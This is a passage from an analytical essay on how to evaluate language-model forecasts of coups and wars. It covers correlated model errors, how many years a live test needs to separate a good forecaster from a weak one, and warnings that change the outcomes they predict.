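Another reply is that people chose the questions. A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Fifty questions about coups in randomly chosen countries would include only one or two coups a year. ForecastBench has far more questions about violence. In an early version, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from ACLED's data, but these followed a few templates.

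Average scores also give little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips scores 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves their coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, which is better.

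Finally, language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among people it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters have errors of similar size, averaging n of them multiplies the part of the squared error that varies between questions by:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

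Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 cuts squared error by about 15%, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 53%. More accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more errors, even when they come from different companies.

Mixing models still has some value. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best combination of five forecasts came from four different models. In FutureEval's spring round, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. But if many foreign ministries relied on similar models, they would probably miss the same coups.

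### How long a live test must run

The rarity of events affects every kind of forecaster. Suppose there are 160 countries and five coups a year, so the base rate is 3.1%. Forecaster A gives every country a 3.1% chance of a coup. Forecaster B gives 16 countries a 15.6% chance and the other 144 a 1.7% chance. B is calibrated, so on average half of the coups happen in its 16 high-risk countries.

The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast p is p(1 − p), which gives:

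A: 0.031 × 0.969 = 0.0303

B: (0.1 × 0.156 × 0.844) + (0.9 × 0.017 × 0.983) = 0.0285

B's lead is therefore only about 0.0017 per country-year, and it is made up of four very different cases.

| Case | Share of country-years | A's squared error | B's squared error | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk country, coup | 1.6% | 0.938 | 0.712 | +0.227 |
| High-risk country, no coup | 8.4% | 0.001 | 0.024 | −0.023 |
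| Other country, coup | 1.6% | 0.938 | 0.966 | −0.027 |
| Other country, no coup | 88.4% | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | +0.0007 |

The standard deviation of these leads is about 0.029, nearly 17 times their average. The standard error of the average after N country-years is 0.029/√N. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors:

N = (2 × 0.0293 / 0.00174)² ≈ 1,140 country-years, or about seven years

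Even after seven years, B's measured lead would by chance fall below two standard errors about half the time. B would need about 14 years to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. These figures also assume that B is compared with a weak forecaster. Telling B apart from a forecaster halfway between A and B, who gave the same 16 countries 9.4% and the others 2.4%, would take about 28 years.

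B would lose to A in about 26% of years, those in which fewer than two of its 16 high-risk countries have a coup. Whether observers classify one event in those countries as a coup changes the year's total score by 0.25, almost as much as B's expected lead of 0.28. In a backtest, a model that would have forecast 3.1% without knowing the outcome, but partly recalled a single coup from its training data, would improve its average score for the year by 0.0044, two and a half times B's real advantage.

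There are ways to shorten the wait, but each has a drawback.

| Change to the test | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Yearly forecasts, Brier score | 7 years |
| Yearly forecasts, logarithmic score | 4 years |
| Monthly forecasts, with B's yearly risks spread evenly | 8 years |
| Monthly forecasts, with 80% of coups in four high-risk countries each month | 4 years |
| An event five times as common, with the same relative risks | Under a year |
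| Three kinds of event, each as rare as coups | 2.5 years |

The logarithmic score gives more credit for assigning a higher probability to an event that happens, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong. A single wrongly recorded coup can greatly worsen a forecaster's score.

Monthly windows give 1,920 forecasts a year but still only five coups to test them against. They shorten the wait for a result only if fresh news helps the forecaster catch more of the coups, and even an excellent forecaster would need nearly four years.

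Researchers can quickly test forecasts of more common events, such as protests and deaths in existing wars. But skill at forecasting these events may not carry over to coups or to new wars in peaceful countries.

Pooling new wars and mass killings with coups gives more events, but one crisis may produce all three in the same country. Crises also come in waves, so forecasts for 160 countries are not 160 independent tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that in a contest with linked outcomes, a forecaster who bets everything on one underlying event has a better chance of winning than an honest one. They recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods.

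A long test can also outlast the system it tests. If a developer replaced its model every six months, a seven-year test would cover 14 models. It could still score the developer's whole published series but would reveal little about the current model.

### When a warning prevents the event

A good forecast can look wrong because somebody acted on it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in the 1920s and thought it ruled out valid economic forecasts. Early warning is prone to the problem because its forecasts are meant to prompt action. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's ranking as a starting point for preventive action.

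If governments respond to B's 16 warnings and prevent a third of the coups in those countries, B's lead over A shrinks by three-quarters, even though B's estimates of the risk were right. If governments prevent half, B scores worse than A, which gave no useful warning. Retraining can make this worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a model that learns from averted outcomes comes to underestimate the risk in cases where nobody intervenes.

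Sometimes no single probability can be right, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about Covid-19 that works equally well for war. Suppose a government sends mediators only if the forecast chance of war is above 50%, and that mediation always prevents a war that would otherwise be certain. A forecast of 90% then leads to peace and a forecast of 40% leads to war, so both are wrong. The solution is to forecast the chance of war with mediators and the chance without them.

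Such conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two situations happens. A forecaster could exaggerate the risk of war without mediators, scare the government into sending them, and get a perfect score for forecasting peace with them. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores do not generally solve this problem. One of their remedies is to base the forecaster's reward partly on how well the decision-maker fares.

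They also mention a simpler approach from Covid-19 forecasting, which is to score only short-range forecasts, since new policies have no time to affect the outcome. But short-range forecasts give governments less time to prevent a crisis. Forecasters could also keep some forecasts sealed until the forecast period ends, although this would mean withholding warnings that might save lives.

Evaluators can also check whether anyone acted on a warning. *The power and limits of data for peace* (Bressan 2024) proposes judging the EU's preventive work by how closely its spending follows its warning system's recommendations. Outsiders cannot do this now because the EU keeps its list of priority countries secret. Bressan also finds that preventive action is often missing. The EU and its member states increased their efforts in Georgia only after war broke out in 2008, and made no serious effort in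 Mali before the 2012 crisis. A developer who attributes a false alarm to successful prevention should therefore be able to name who acted, when and how.

### What a claim should state

Anyone who claims that a language model can forecast coups, wars or unrest should state:

- **The registration date.** This is when the developer published the forecasts or deposited them with someone else. If the test was a backtest, the claim should list the ways in which later information could still have leaked in, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends.
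- **The baseline.** For deaths this should include Conflictology, and for coups at least the base rate and a simple statistical model with the same current data. The claim should mark any baseline added after the test began, as Hegre and colleagues did.
- **A separate score for onsets.** This should cover countries that have been peaceful for years, and give the number of onsets as well as the precision and recall.
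- **All the questions asked.** The list should include every country and period, the questions that organisers cancelled, and any other versions of the system that the developer tested.
- **Who scored it.** The claim should name the person or body that decided what had happened and whether they had a stake in the result.
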